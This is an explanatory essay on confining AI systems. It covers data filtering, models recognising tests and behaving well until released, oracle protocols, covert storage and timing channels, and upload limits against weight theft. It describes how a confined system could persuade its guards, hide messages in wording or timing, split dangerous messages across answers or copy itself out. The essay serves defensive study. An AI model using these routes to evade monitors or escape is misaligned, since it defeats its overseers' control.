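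The researchers first had a language model compile a list of key terms from 24,453 biology documents. A simple program then searched the training data for these terms and flagged suspect documents. The stronger version of the filter discarded every flagged document, removing 8.42 per cent of the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent of a shorter final stage. In the weaker version, a small classifier examined the flagged documents in the final stage, and the researchers discarded 4.96 per cent of that stage. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computing power used for training.

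The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge related to the dangerous kind. In the standard set, always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing. They therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in a second test they had the model rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did about as well as chance on the second test and showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

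The filtered models also substantially resisted relearning the missing knowledge when the researchers trained them further on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, in 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which suppress knowledge after a model has acquired it, generally failed within several hundred steps. This suggests that filtering keeps the knowledge out of the model, while the other methods mostly hide knowledge it still has.

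The gap closed when O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, which the models used well. A search tool would have the same effect, so filtering restricts a confined system only while the operators also control what it reads. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in this for companies that run models on their own servers. Such a company could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. It could then grant or refuse part of the model's knowledge as an input, as in the early proposals.

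It is uncertain how well filtering would work for the knowledge that matters most to confinement. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as toxic language, which don't depend on precise knowledge. Knowing how to influence people seems closer to a general tendency. A model can learn something about it from letters, novels and arguments, and plenty of these would remain after removing 8 per cent of the documents. The design of a particular laboratory's sandbox is much more like a fact about a virus, so a developer could reasonably try to filter it out. The experiment did not test filtering of either persuasion or sandbox designs, and its models were far smaller and less capable than leading ones.

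Filters also make mistakes. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so discarding whole documents can remove too much good material. It therefore studies filtering individual tokens. It also recalls the surprising finding that early language models sometimes acquired knowledge that seemed absent from their training data. A developer who has removed every document on a subject should still test whether the model knows about it.

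Teaching a model falsehoods worked worse than leaving facts out. O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately incorrect biology into the final stage of training and found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* states that most leading developers do some basic filtering of training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers who mentioned filtering explained precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the model's developer removed sexual content and sensitive personal information, among other material, and left filters designed for individual harms to future work. Removing personal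 information protects privacy, but it may also leave a model with less information about the people who guard it.

### What the prompt gives away

After training, information reaches the model through its prompt, the files it opens and the replies from software tools. For light containment, Babcock and colleagues recommend not supplying sensitive information. They suggest a content filter as an aid, because a researcher may overlook something sensitive in a larger dataset, but they leave the final decision to the researcher.

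A model that has to repair a program needs the program and a description of the fault. It does not need the name of the person who will review the repair, or the times at which anyone checks the logs. Operators can leave out such details at almost no cost. (Files can also contain hostile instructions, which are dangerous whether or not they reveal anything.)

It is harder to decide whether to tell a system about its restrictions. A system that is trying to obey can't respect a boundary it doesn't know about, so telling it which sites it may contact will prevent some accidents. But a system trying to escape could use the same list to decide where to begin. Accidents are probably the more common problem with present-day models, which favours telling them the rules but not how operators enforce them. What operators say about the boundary should at least be true. Some have wrongly told models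 that they had no internet access, and a model that believes this may mistake a real website for part of an exercise.

### Recognising a test

It is particularly hard to hide from a language model that it is being tested. Remarks about being tested appear in some models' written reasoning. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the research organisation Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, recorded a rise in such remarks from 20 to 80 per cent during training. These figures depend on what the researchers count. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026), for example, includes remarks about a "sandbox" or a "simulated environment".

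Such remarks give only a lower limit on how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it. Li and colleagues therefore asked models directly. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of ordinary use, and had 12 models classify each transcript by answering up to five questions, such as whether it came from a benchmark or from real use. They chose the questions separately for each model, since questions that worked well for one could do badly for another.

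The main measure, called AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Within each of the three commercial families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's), the newest model scored highest.

The transcripts of ordinary use behind these figures came from public sources and may not resemble any company's real traffic. All the judging models tended to see conversations involving Claude models as more like ordinary use. Which model had produced a transcript accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in ratings of ordinary use. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, but this holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has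 tested.

### From good behaviour inside to good behaviour outside

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does, and there is some evidence that it does. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being in a test, and this changed its behaviour on safety-related tasks. A model that recognises a test may behave better in order to pass, or worse because it believes that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

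A dangerous system that can tell whether it is confined may behave well until it is released, like the patient system in the earlier calculation. People usually infer from a trial without incident that a system will also behave well outside, but this assumes that it would act much the same in both places.

But a system that recognises tests imperfectly takes a risk when it acts on its guesses. Suppose that a dangerous system misbehaves only when it is confident that it is in real use, and that its confidence follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for tests and one for real use. At an AUROC of 0.89, a system cautious enough to mistake only one test in 1,000 for real use would recognise about 9 per cent of real uses. With the same caution, it would recognise about 2 per cent at 0.76 and about 22 per cent at 0.95, the AUROC that Li and colleagues cite from an earlier study of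 models carrying out tasks with tools.

If the operators run 1,000 independent tests and notice every misstep, they will catch this system with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, so a large, varied set of tests is still worth having. Tests built from the same template are much less useful, because a system that recognises one will probably recognise them all. A system that goes undetected could do a lot of harm by acting in 9 per cent of a million conversations.

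A strict communication level makes it easier for a system to recognise that it is confined. A language model that can only answer yes or no, with no files and no network, has good reason to think that it is not in ordinary use, so the restriction is itself an in-leak. This gives operators another reason to distrust good behaviour at the strict end of the scale.

Operators can try to make tests look more like ordinary use. Researchers at OpenAI proposed doing this by taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected the ratings, even when testers replaced the last nine messages.

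Operators can also make ordinary use more like the test by keeping the same restrictions in place afterward. A model that works behind the same allowlist (the list of outside sites it may contact) in testing and in service has fewer clues to tell the two apart. Its good record supports continued use behind that allowlist but is much weaker evidence for removing it.

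## What can a system restricted to short answers safely do?

Operators can't undo what a language model learned in pretraining, but they can still control what it sends out. One strict rule is to let a system, called an oracle, act on the world only by answering questions. Operators can tighten this rule by accepting only short answers, or by designing the reward so that the system gains nothing from influencing its readers.

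Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed oracles in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, argues mainly that an oracle is safer because it has no manipulators and so cannot build anything. A very capable system with access to a factory would have many ways to get out. The paper also argues that a safe oracle is much easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous system to act on their own values, but they would all agree that an oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately.

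An oracle can still do harm through its answers. It could persuade its guards to release it, or supply a brilliant design with a flaw that nobody can detect. Even without aims of its own, it could become so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off. Restricting it to short answers rules out the flawed design, since a yes or no can't contain one, and slows persuasion, but does little to keep the economy from depending on it.

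### How much a short answer can carry

An answer chosen from N options carries at most log₂ N bits, as with Lampson's bill, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. If the system may also answer "undetermined", as the companion paper suggests, the maximum rises to about 1.6 bits. A probability given to three digits has roughly 1,000 possible values, so it can carry about 10 bits, or about as much as six of the three-way answers. The longer answer may still be better if it saves the operators from asking six more questions.

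The total information in many answers matters more than the size of any one. A thousand yes-or-no answers can carry up to 1,000 bits, enough for 200 letters and spaces at five bits per character, or a short paragraph. Resetting the system after each answer makes such a message harder to send, because the system loses its record of which parts it has sent. But it might be able to work out its place in the series from a date or serial number in the question.

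A system that chooses its own wording can hide a message in a correct answer. If the answer contains ten words that each have one good synonym, there are 1,024 correct versions, and the choice among them can carry 10 bits. A yes-or-no question has only one correct answer, so a system that controls nothing else, such as the timing of its reply, can send a message of its own only if it will answer wrongly when the message requires it.

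### Safe questions

Yampolskiy proposed a protocol that allows only "safe questions." People must be able to find the answer without the system's help, the possible answers must seem about equally likely, and the answer must fit into one bit. A group of experts can review each question before anyone asks it.

In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer. Each would take about three years of hard work to develop and test, and she thinks they are equally likely to work. If she starts with the wrong one, humanity still gets a cure, but three years later. She asks the system which to try first.

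The table shows the average number of years until there is a cure, assuming exactly one of the two works. The last column changes the example so that the scientist already has good reason to favour one of them.

| Who chooses the first cure to test | Both equally likely | One 90% likely, the other 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist alone | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| A system that is always right | 3 | 3 |
| A system that is always wrong | 6 | 6 |

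When the cures are equally likely, a reliable system saves the scientist 1.5 years and a hostile one wastes 1.5 years. When she already favours one cure, a reliable system saves only 0.3 years and a hostile one wastes 2.7. She should follow the system's advice in that case only if it is right more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with more than 50 per cent when the cures are equally likely. Yampolskiy's condition of equal likelihood therefore limits the system to questions where help saves the most time and sabotage wastes the least.

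The three conditions limit which useful questions can be asked, but two of them are easier to meet than they look. If there are 20 possible cures and none stands out, the scientist can divide them into two groups of ten and ask which group contains the one that works. The two answers are equally likely, and the reply fits into one bit. The remaining condition is that people could have found the answer unaided, which is doubtful here because testing all 20 cures could take them 60 years. The more time an answer would save, the less plausible it is that people could have managed without it. The protocol suits decisions about the order in which to do work that people had already planned. These decisions are common in research, but they are a small part of what people hope to get from a superintelligent system.

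Yampolskiy also claimed that asking such a question speeds up progress without changing the outcome, as if the scientist were a very lucky guesser. This is true only if exactly one cure works. If both work, she stops after the first success, so the system's answer determines which drug the world gets, and the two may differ in side effects or price. The experts should therefore also require that they would accept either course if a coin toss had chosen it.

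Even with this condition, a series of answers can steer people a long way. A coin toss picks the worse of two acceptable courses half the time, and a hostile system picks it every time, so one answer at most doubles the chance of the worse result. Twenty answers choose among about a million sequences of decisions. Coin tosses would produce the worst sequence about once in a million attempts, while a hostile system that people always obeyed could produce it every time. Experts who review the questions one by one never see the sequence as a whole. (Some writers argue that even one bit can do great harm.)

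A further objection is that success creates pressure to loosen the rules. People who have received a hundred correct answers will want to ask for reasons, and then for cures that nobody has thought of. But good behaviour under strict limits is only weak evidence of how a system would behave under looser ones, such as being allowed to write a paragraph. Each step can look harmless, since doubling the number of permitted answers adds only one bit, but ten doublings turn two options into 2,048. Yampolskiy's protocol does not stop operators from changing its rules. Commercial developers are far from following it, and sell browsing assistants that write and search without such limits.

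### Checking a sample of answers

If people can answer the questions themselves, they can also check some of the system's answers. The companion paper recommends checking about a thousand, chosen at random after the system has answered, so that the system cannot behave differently on the questions that will be checked. If all thousand answers are correct, the system is probably wrong less than 0.3 per cent of the time, because a system with a higher error rate would get all thousand right less than 5 per cent of the time.

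Checking a random sample of answers limits how often the system is wrong, but not how much harm one wrong answer can do. If a system gives 100,000 answers and lies only in the one where a lie would do the most harm, a random check of 1,000 answers has a 1 per cent chance of finding the lie.

The companion paper also suggests putting the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate with each other. To deceive people, they would all have to choose the same lie. This works badly with yes-or-no questions, because each has only one wrong answer, so any two liars will agree. If there are 1,024 options, two systems that choose their lies at random will agree only about once in 1,023 attempts. Shortening the answers therefore reduces what a system can send but makes its lies harder to expose by comparing answers.

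### Reward for answers that nobody reads

Yampolskiy's protocol restricts questions and answers but does not change the system's motives. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried to remove the motive for manipulation. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, seeks as much reward as possible, and would get the most reward from an answer that persuades or tricks people into releasing it. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. If its operators always switched it off before anyone read its answer, it would have no reason to manipulate people, but it would also have no reason to answer correctly.

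Their "counterfactual oracle" gets round this. People ask about a quantity F that they can measure later, such as a company's profit, and the oracle gives an answer o. In most cases the oracle then receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read the answer. Occasionally, at random, the apparatus hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automated system then waits until the true value of F is known, scores the answer and gives the oracle its reward. The rule is

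R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle can expect the best score by answering with the expected value of F. One such rule is minus the squared error, −(F − o)².

Suppose a company's profit will be either 4 or 8, with equal probability, if nobody reads the forecast. The chance of an erasure is 1 per cent. If the oracle answers 6, its squared error after an erasure is always 4, so its expected reward is −0.04. If it answers 7, the squared error is either 9 or 1, averaging 5, so its expected reward is −0.05. The best answer is therefore 6. If the oracle instead writes something to win its release, it still gets zero when people read it, and it gets a bad score when they don't.

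The oracle thus predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed the effect by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased unread. Its error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on those that people read, because reading an otherwise correct forecast raised the company's profit by 30 per cent.

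An oracle rewarded for being right after people had read its forecast would instead say 10.5. The company would then make 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, so the forecast would make itself true. Sometimes more than one forecast can make itself true. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe a trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices rise, and if it predicts a fall, people sell and prices fall. Either forecast would be accurate. One could ask the oracle to choose the one that is better for humanity, but then it would need the right values, and the communists and libertarians who agreed about accurate answers would disagree again.

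The counterfactual oracle avoids this choice, but its answers are less useful when people's reactions matter, because they describe a world in which nobody reacted. They are most useful as warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them. A counterfactual oracle loses no reward if people prevent an accident it predicted, unlike an oracle rewarded for being right in the real world.

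### What the counterfactual design assumes

The oracle must be unable to manipulate the automated system that scores its answers or to influence whether an erasure happens. If the score is minus the squared error, the oracle's reward is never above zero, so an oracle that could prevent erasures would do so and would then have no reason to be accurate.

The operators have to be able to specify and measure whatever they ask about. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if, after an erasure, someone really does test the treatment and report the result to the scoring system. Applied to Yampolskiy's cancer cures, with a 1 per cent chance of an erasure, the oracle would need about 10,000 questions to receive 100 scores, and each score would take three years to arrive. (Several teams could run their tests at the same time.)

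After an erasure, the operators must not put the same question to another oracle. If the first oracle expects this, it will predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, and its own answer may again be partly self-fulfilling. Rubi and Johannes think operators would find this rule hard to keep. The operators still want to know the answer, so they will probably ask again in different words. The answers to related questions can also reveal the hidden answer.

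Armstrong's competition for good questions to ask an oracle illustrates some of these limits. *Contest* (Armstrong, 2019) requires the oracle to receive its whole reward within one episode, so that the oracle has no reason to plan beyond that episode. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020), the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle were to have it predict what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. In one entry, for example, the oracle would predict the best posts that would appear on an AI alignment forum if nobody saw its answer. Readers would then get early access to posts that should resemble what people would have written anyway.

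Other participants found a weakness in using the oracle this way. If the oracle predicts a long text from the future, it also predicts whatever a hostile AI might write there, and that AI could write its text to influence the people who read the prediction now. This argument assumes that the hostile AI would make some effort on behalf of a world other than its own, since it exists only in the future where nobody read the oracle's answer. The danger is remote if the question is about a profit, but much less remote if it asks for a whole essay. A counterfactual oracle may give answers of any length, because the design relies on the reward to prevent manipulation.

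*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. The operators would then lose no real answers. However, they would need to control the world model the system plans with, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke's version only requires them to control the system's reward. A discussion called *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* questions whether the idea would reduce manipulation by AI systems other than purpose-built oracles.

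### Rewards for picking from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, gets its reward after people have read its answer and acted on it. Its safety depends on the list of permitted answers, none of which may be one that could lead to the oracle's release. To make the list, the operators might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Nobody knows how to make that estimate reliably, so a cautious operator would set a very low limit.

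For instance, the operators might list five companies and ask which one's shares will do best next week. A suitable reward is (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r is the chosen company's rank. Choosing the best of the five earns 1, the second best earns 0.75, and the worst earns 0.

If an oracle is asked which share will rise most next week, people who read its answer before the week begins may make it true. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle says anything, which they call "top answer preserving". Suppose share A would rise by 5 per cent and share B by 4 per cent if the oracle stayed silent. If being named adds half a percentage point to a share's rise, the oracle has to name A to be right. If it adds two points, the oracle can name either, because naming B would make it rise by 6 per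 cent and overtake A. Operators would therefore need to know roughly how strongly people will react, which is often as hard to predict as the share prices.

This design can handle questions that have no clear measure of success. *Contest* gives the example of choosing which AI safety research to fund from a million possible projects, an answer that carries about 20 bits. The operators fund the team that the oracle recommends and another team chosen at random, and after a year they reward the oracle if they judge its team to have done better. But this rewards the oracle for choosing a team that will impress the judges after a year, which may not be the team that does the most useful work. A participant in the competition also worried that if one option would stop a hostile AI from arising, the oracle might recommend a different one if the hostile AI would reward it generously after taking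 over.

### When several oracles coordinate

Answers that are safe individually may be unsafe in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke suppose that operators trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. The operators might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each half comes from a list of 32 safe messages, but nobody has established that all 1,024 combinations are safe. If some combination would get both oracles released, each has a reason to supply its part.

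The arrangement is safe, on their assumptions, if the operators can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. The same applies to a single oracle that answers many questions. It must care only about the reward for its current answer, since otherwise it could split a dangerous message across many harmless answers. But checking each answer before asking the next question can be extremely slow. In Yampolskiy's cancer-cure example, a thousand questions would take at least 3,000 years.

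Counterfactual oracles can also undermine each other even if none of them aims to escape. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask its own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle makes its forecast on the assumption that nobody will read it but people will read the other one.

Under the rule from Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, if the second oracle forecasts a profit of 6, the first should forecast 7.8, because that is what the company will make once people read the forecast of 6. The second should then forecast 8.88, and so on. At least one oracle has a reason to change its forecast unless both forecast 10.5, which is the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was meant to prevent.

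Rubi and Johannes conclude that the oracles would have to predict a world in which oracles do not and cannot exist. Nobody knows how to train a system to do this, because operators can hide an oracle's answer but cannot create a world without oracles in which to score it. The predictions would also be less useful, since a world without oracles would differ from ours in many other ways. They suggest that the oracle instead predict what would happen if a simpler system with a fixed forecast took its place. If the simple forecast in the profit example were 6, the oracle would predict 7.8, and the process would stop there.

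### From the reward rule to a trained system

Armstrong and O'Rourke proved their results for an oracle that seeks exactly the reward they define. Training a neural network with that reward does not guarantee that the network will seek it. Rubi and Johannes discuss an oracle trained on historical data, where its predictions never affected the outcome. Such an oracle might have learned either to ignore its own influence or to use it, and both kinds would perform equally well in training.

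An oracle might also have learned to optimize its accuracy over all the questions it will ever answer. An oracle that maximizes its total score would then try to bring about a stream of easy questions, and one that minimizes its errors would try to avoid questions altogether. Even a counterfactual oracle could distort its answers to influence which questions it gets later. Rubi and Johannes think ordinary training plausibly produces oracles that optimize only for the current question, but they know of no way to guarantee or test for this.

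The experiment with 26 companies shows that learning from erasures produces the intended forecasts. Its network, which had a single hidden layer of 128 neurons and learned 26 numbers, was too small to plan an escape. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about whether the reward would restrain a system that could plan one. A commenter on Rubi and Johannes's article described work on testing whether language models look beyond the current answer, but the main experiment in that work was still in progress and used a definition that not all researchers accepted.

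## Why is it hard to close unintended channels, and does a small leak mean small harm?

Limiting a system to yes-or-no answers controls the content of its replies but not their timing. If an observer can tell in which second of a minute a reply arrived, the arrival time can carry up to log₂ 60 bits, or about 5.9. Together with the answer itself, a reply meant to carry one bit can therefore carry nearly seven.

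The extra capacity belongs to a covert channel. To control such channels, operators have to find them, estimate how much information each can carry, and then remove or narrow them. Engineers developed many of the methods for doing this for military computers that held both secret and unclassified material.

### Finding the channels

Security engineers sort covert channels by what carries the signal, and they include Lampson's storage channels. In a timing channel, a program signals by changing how long something takes. Physical emissions are the radio waves, heat, sound and fluctuations in power use that a computer produces. They are especially difficult for defenders because the receiver doesn't need to share a computer or a network with the confined system, so unplugging the network cable doesn't stop them.

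Defenders deal with emissions mainly through the building and its equipment. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), named after the highest of RAND's five security levels, proposes controls for AI data centres that face the most capable state attackers. It calls for shielding that keeps radio signals inside the perimeter, dedicated power equipment that stops outsiders from analysing the power line, and a ban on wireless devices.

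Engineers can search more systematically for storage and timing channels. One common method, the shared resource matrix, uses a table. Each row is a resource that programs share, such as a file, a disk or a printer queue, and each column is an operation that a program can perform. The analyst marks which operations can change each resource and which can reveal its state. If the confined program can change a resource and someone outside can observe the change, that resource is a possible channel.

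The analyst has to trace indirect dependencies as well as obvious ones, until no new ones turn up. For example, an attempt to save a file may fail because the disk is full, so the operation reveals something about the disk as well as the file. Software can do part of this work. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a US government publication for sellers and evaluators of secure computers, describes several tools, including one that analyses source code. The center's examples of unintended channels include programs competing for a device controller, or for the mechanisms that make them wait for one another.

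But the matrix contains only the resources that the analyst thought to include. An analysis based on a system's specification misses whatever the specification omits, such as the small, fast memories inside a processor, whose contents affect how quickly the next program runs. In 1973, Lampson could not see how to list every channel, and the matrix organises the list without ensuring that it is complete. The analysis also covers only one version of a system. AI companies often change the hardware and software of their clusters, so a search done in January may be largely out of date by June.

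### How much a noisy channel can carry

Covert channels are usually noisy, because other programs affect the same resources. Take a channel that carries a 0 or a 1 at each use, and let p be the probability that noise flips the signal. Its capacity in bits per use is

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p), the entropy, here measures the receiver's uncertainty about whether noise flipped a given signal. The formula subtracts this uncertainty from the one bit a perfect signal would carry. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, proved that a suitable code can send information at any rate below C with as few errors as one likes, and that no code can do this above C.

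If noise flips 11 per cent of the signals, the channel carries about half a bit per use. One might expect 0.89 bits, since 89 per cent of the signals arrive correctly. The loss is larger because the receiver doesn't know which signals are wrong, and the sender has to use up some of the channel on making the errors detectable. At 50 per cent, what arrives has no connection with what the sender sent, and the capacity is zero. (If noise flipped every signal, the capacity would be a full bit again, since the receiver could simply reverse them all.)

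Defenders can reduce a channel's capacity by adding noise, which raises the probability p that a bit is flipped in transit. When p is close to one half, the capacity is roughly 2.9 × (½ − p)² bits per use. Raising p from 40 to 49 per cent shrinks ½ − p tenfold and so cuts the capacity about a hundredfold, from 0.029 to 0.00029 bits per use.

If a program can use the channel 1,000 times a second, even the fainter signal carries about 25,000 bits a day. The formula implies Lampson's warning that a covert channel works as long as the effect on performance is not exactly zero.

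### Releasing output at fixed times

Some timing channels have no noise at all. Suppose each of a system's replies takes either 1 or 2 seconds, the next one starts immediately, and an observer can measure the gaps exactly. Let N(t) be the number of different sequences of replies that fill exactly t seconds. Every sequence ends in either a 1-second reply or a 2-second reply, so

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

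Gaps of one or two seconds can fill 1 second in one way and 2 seconds in two ways. Each later count is the sum of the previous two, giving 3, 5, 8 and so on, up to 89 for ten seconds. The gaps alone can therefore carry one of 89 messages in that time, or about 6.5 bits. Over longer periods, the number of possible messages grows by a factor of about 1.618 each second. By Shannon's rule, this factor is the positive solution of x⁻¹ + x⁻² = 1, and its base-2 logarithm gives the capacity, about 0.69 bits per second.

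If the operators hold every finished reply and release exactly one every 2 seconds, any ten seconds of output contain five evenly spaced replies. Only one sequence of gaps is possible, so the timing carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The fixed schedule removes the timing channel, rather than only narrowing it as noise does, because the release times no longer depend on anything the system does.

Sending replies on a fixed schedule delays them. In this example, no reply waits more than a second, but if most replies take five seconds and a few take ten minutes, a schedule that suits the slowest makes nearly everyone wait ten minutes. With a shorter schedule, the system will sometimes miss its slot, and an empty slot can itself carry up to one bit. The operators could fill the slot with a dummy reply, which would hide the miss from someone who sees only encrypted traffic, but not from the person who reads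 the replies.

A fixed schedule also leaves other channels open. The length of a reply can still carry information unless the operators pad every reply to the same length, and another program on the same processor may detect how heavily the system is using it.

### How much leakage the 1985 criteria tolerated

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which dates from 1983 and became a department standard in December 1985, allowed some covert channels to remain. It classed a bandwidth above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak information as fast as an ordinary device could display it. Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings. The criteria also recommended that systems be able, where possible, to record the use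 of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators could notice a serious leak.

The department accepted slow channels because they were built into the design of any machine that held material at several levels of secrecy. Programs on such a machine share a processor, memory and disks, and each shared part may be a channel. Giving every level its own machine would remove these channels but lose most of the benefit of sharing.

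A channel that leaks one bit per second carries 86,400 bits a day, which at five bits per character is about 17,000 characters, or several pages of text. A spy who wanted thousands of documents would need a faster channel, and the slow leak would give administrators time to notice. But the thresholds apply to each channel separately, so twenty channels just below 1 bit per second could together carry nearly 20 bits per second.

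The speed of a terminal is also unrelated to the value of the data. A 256-bit encryption key may protect an entire archive. A channel of 1 bit per second, at the limit of what the criteria accepted, would carry that key in 4 minutes and 16 seconds.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

An AI company's model weights are very hard to steal through a slow channel. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that weights are very large files, unlike the emails or source code that defenders usually have to protect. A company might therefore limit the total data leaving its servers so strictly that attackers could not get the weights out even after completely taking over the servers. The same limit also works against a model that tries to send out a copy of itself.

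The table shows how long different secrets take to leave at different rates. The last two rates are the thresholds from 1985.

| Rate | One terabyte of weights | A 256-bit key | One yes-or-no fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.0003 seconds | 1 microsecond |
| 1 kilobit per second | 254 years | 0.26 seconds | 1 millisecond |
| 100 bits per second | 2,500 years | 2.6 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
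| 1 bit per second | 250,000 years | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 1 second |

A limit like this depends only on how much data leaves and how fast. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* contrasts network taps, which usually examine the content of traffic, with similar limits on the links between chips. A cap on volume doesn't require anyone to recognise stolen weights, so disguising them doesn't help the thief.

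Limiting outgoing data is difficult because the company's customers use the same connection. In February 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes per word, that is 600 gigabytes a day. A limit just high enough for that traffic would let a terabyte of weights out in 1.7 days.

A thief who used the whole connection would block every customer's replies, though, and someone would surely notice. To stay hidden, the thief could use only the spare capacity. If this is 5 per cent of the limit, stealing a terabyte takes about 33 days. If the company divides its traffic equally among ten sites, each with its own limit, a thief at one site needs about 11 months. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* describes a further improvement, compressing the replies before they leave the processors and expanding them on the other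 side. Text compresses better than weights do, so the company can tighten the limit without slowing its customers. If the replies shrink to a quarter of their size, the theft takes about four times as long.

Anthropic's May 2025 security announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, described the company's "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, even for attackers who had already broken into much of its network.

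In the accompanying report, Anthropic added that it might one day have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection, and that the limits were a step towards this. It also reported that setting limits had the side benefit of forcing its staff to find out how data was leaving its internal systems. An analyst looking for covert channels needs much the same information.

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic put the limits first in a list of ten notable security controls and said they made theft of its multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. It didn't give the rate, which matters because a terabyte takes 93 days to send at 1 megabit per second but only about two and a quarter hours at 1 gigabit. The company also said its protections were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states with novel methods of attack. Its second risk report, in August 2026,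 still listed the limits, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is. But Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying the six, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits were among them.

OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes research systems that block outgoing connections by default and permit only those on an allowlist. An allowlist controls where data may go but not how much a system sends to an approved destination, so it works well with Anthropic's limits on how fast data may leave.

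The SL5 Standard goes further and calls for hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if nobody detects the theft. To leave room for legitimate traffic, it suggests removing a model's reasoning from its replies before they leave the protected area, and moving systems that need a lot of data into that area. It acknowledges that the method assumes a model much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where that isn't true, operators need other controls.

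The same assumption explains why the limit does so little to protect small secrets. At a rate so low that stealing the weights would take 254 years, stealing a key would take about a quarter of a second.

### When the sender chooses what to leak

Schroeder de Witt's argument about "strategic confinement" centres on the difference between weights and keys. Lampson advised customers who could not remove a channel to reduce its capacity. Schroeder de Witt accepts that this limits how much information gets out, but denies that it limits the harm.

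He begins with the customer who cannot check her bill. She knows only an upper limit on the leak, which is the channel's estimated capacity multiplied by the number of messages.

He then assumes that the sender and the receiver can both reason and share some knowledge of the world. Such parties can often coordinate without communicating. For example, two people who win a prize only if they write down the same positive number will often both write 1, because each expects the other to find it the obvious choice. Economists call such a choice a Schelling point, after Thomas Schelling.

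The remaining premise is that the data contains or implies a fact that takes very little information to state but would do great harm if leaked, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. If the sender and receiver can both see that this fact matters most, the sender doesn't have to use the channel to explain which fact it is reporting. It only has to send the answer, which may take just one bit. If the customer's file is a million bits long, she may limit the leak to a millionth of her data and still suffer most of the harm the file could cause.

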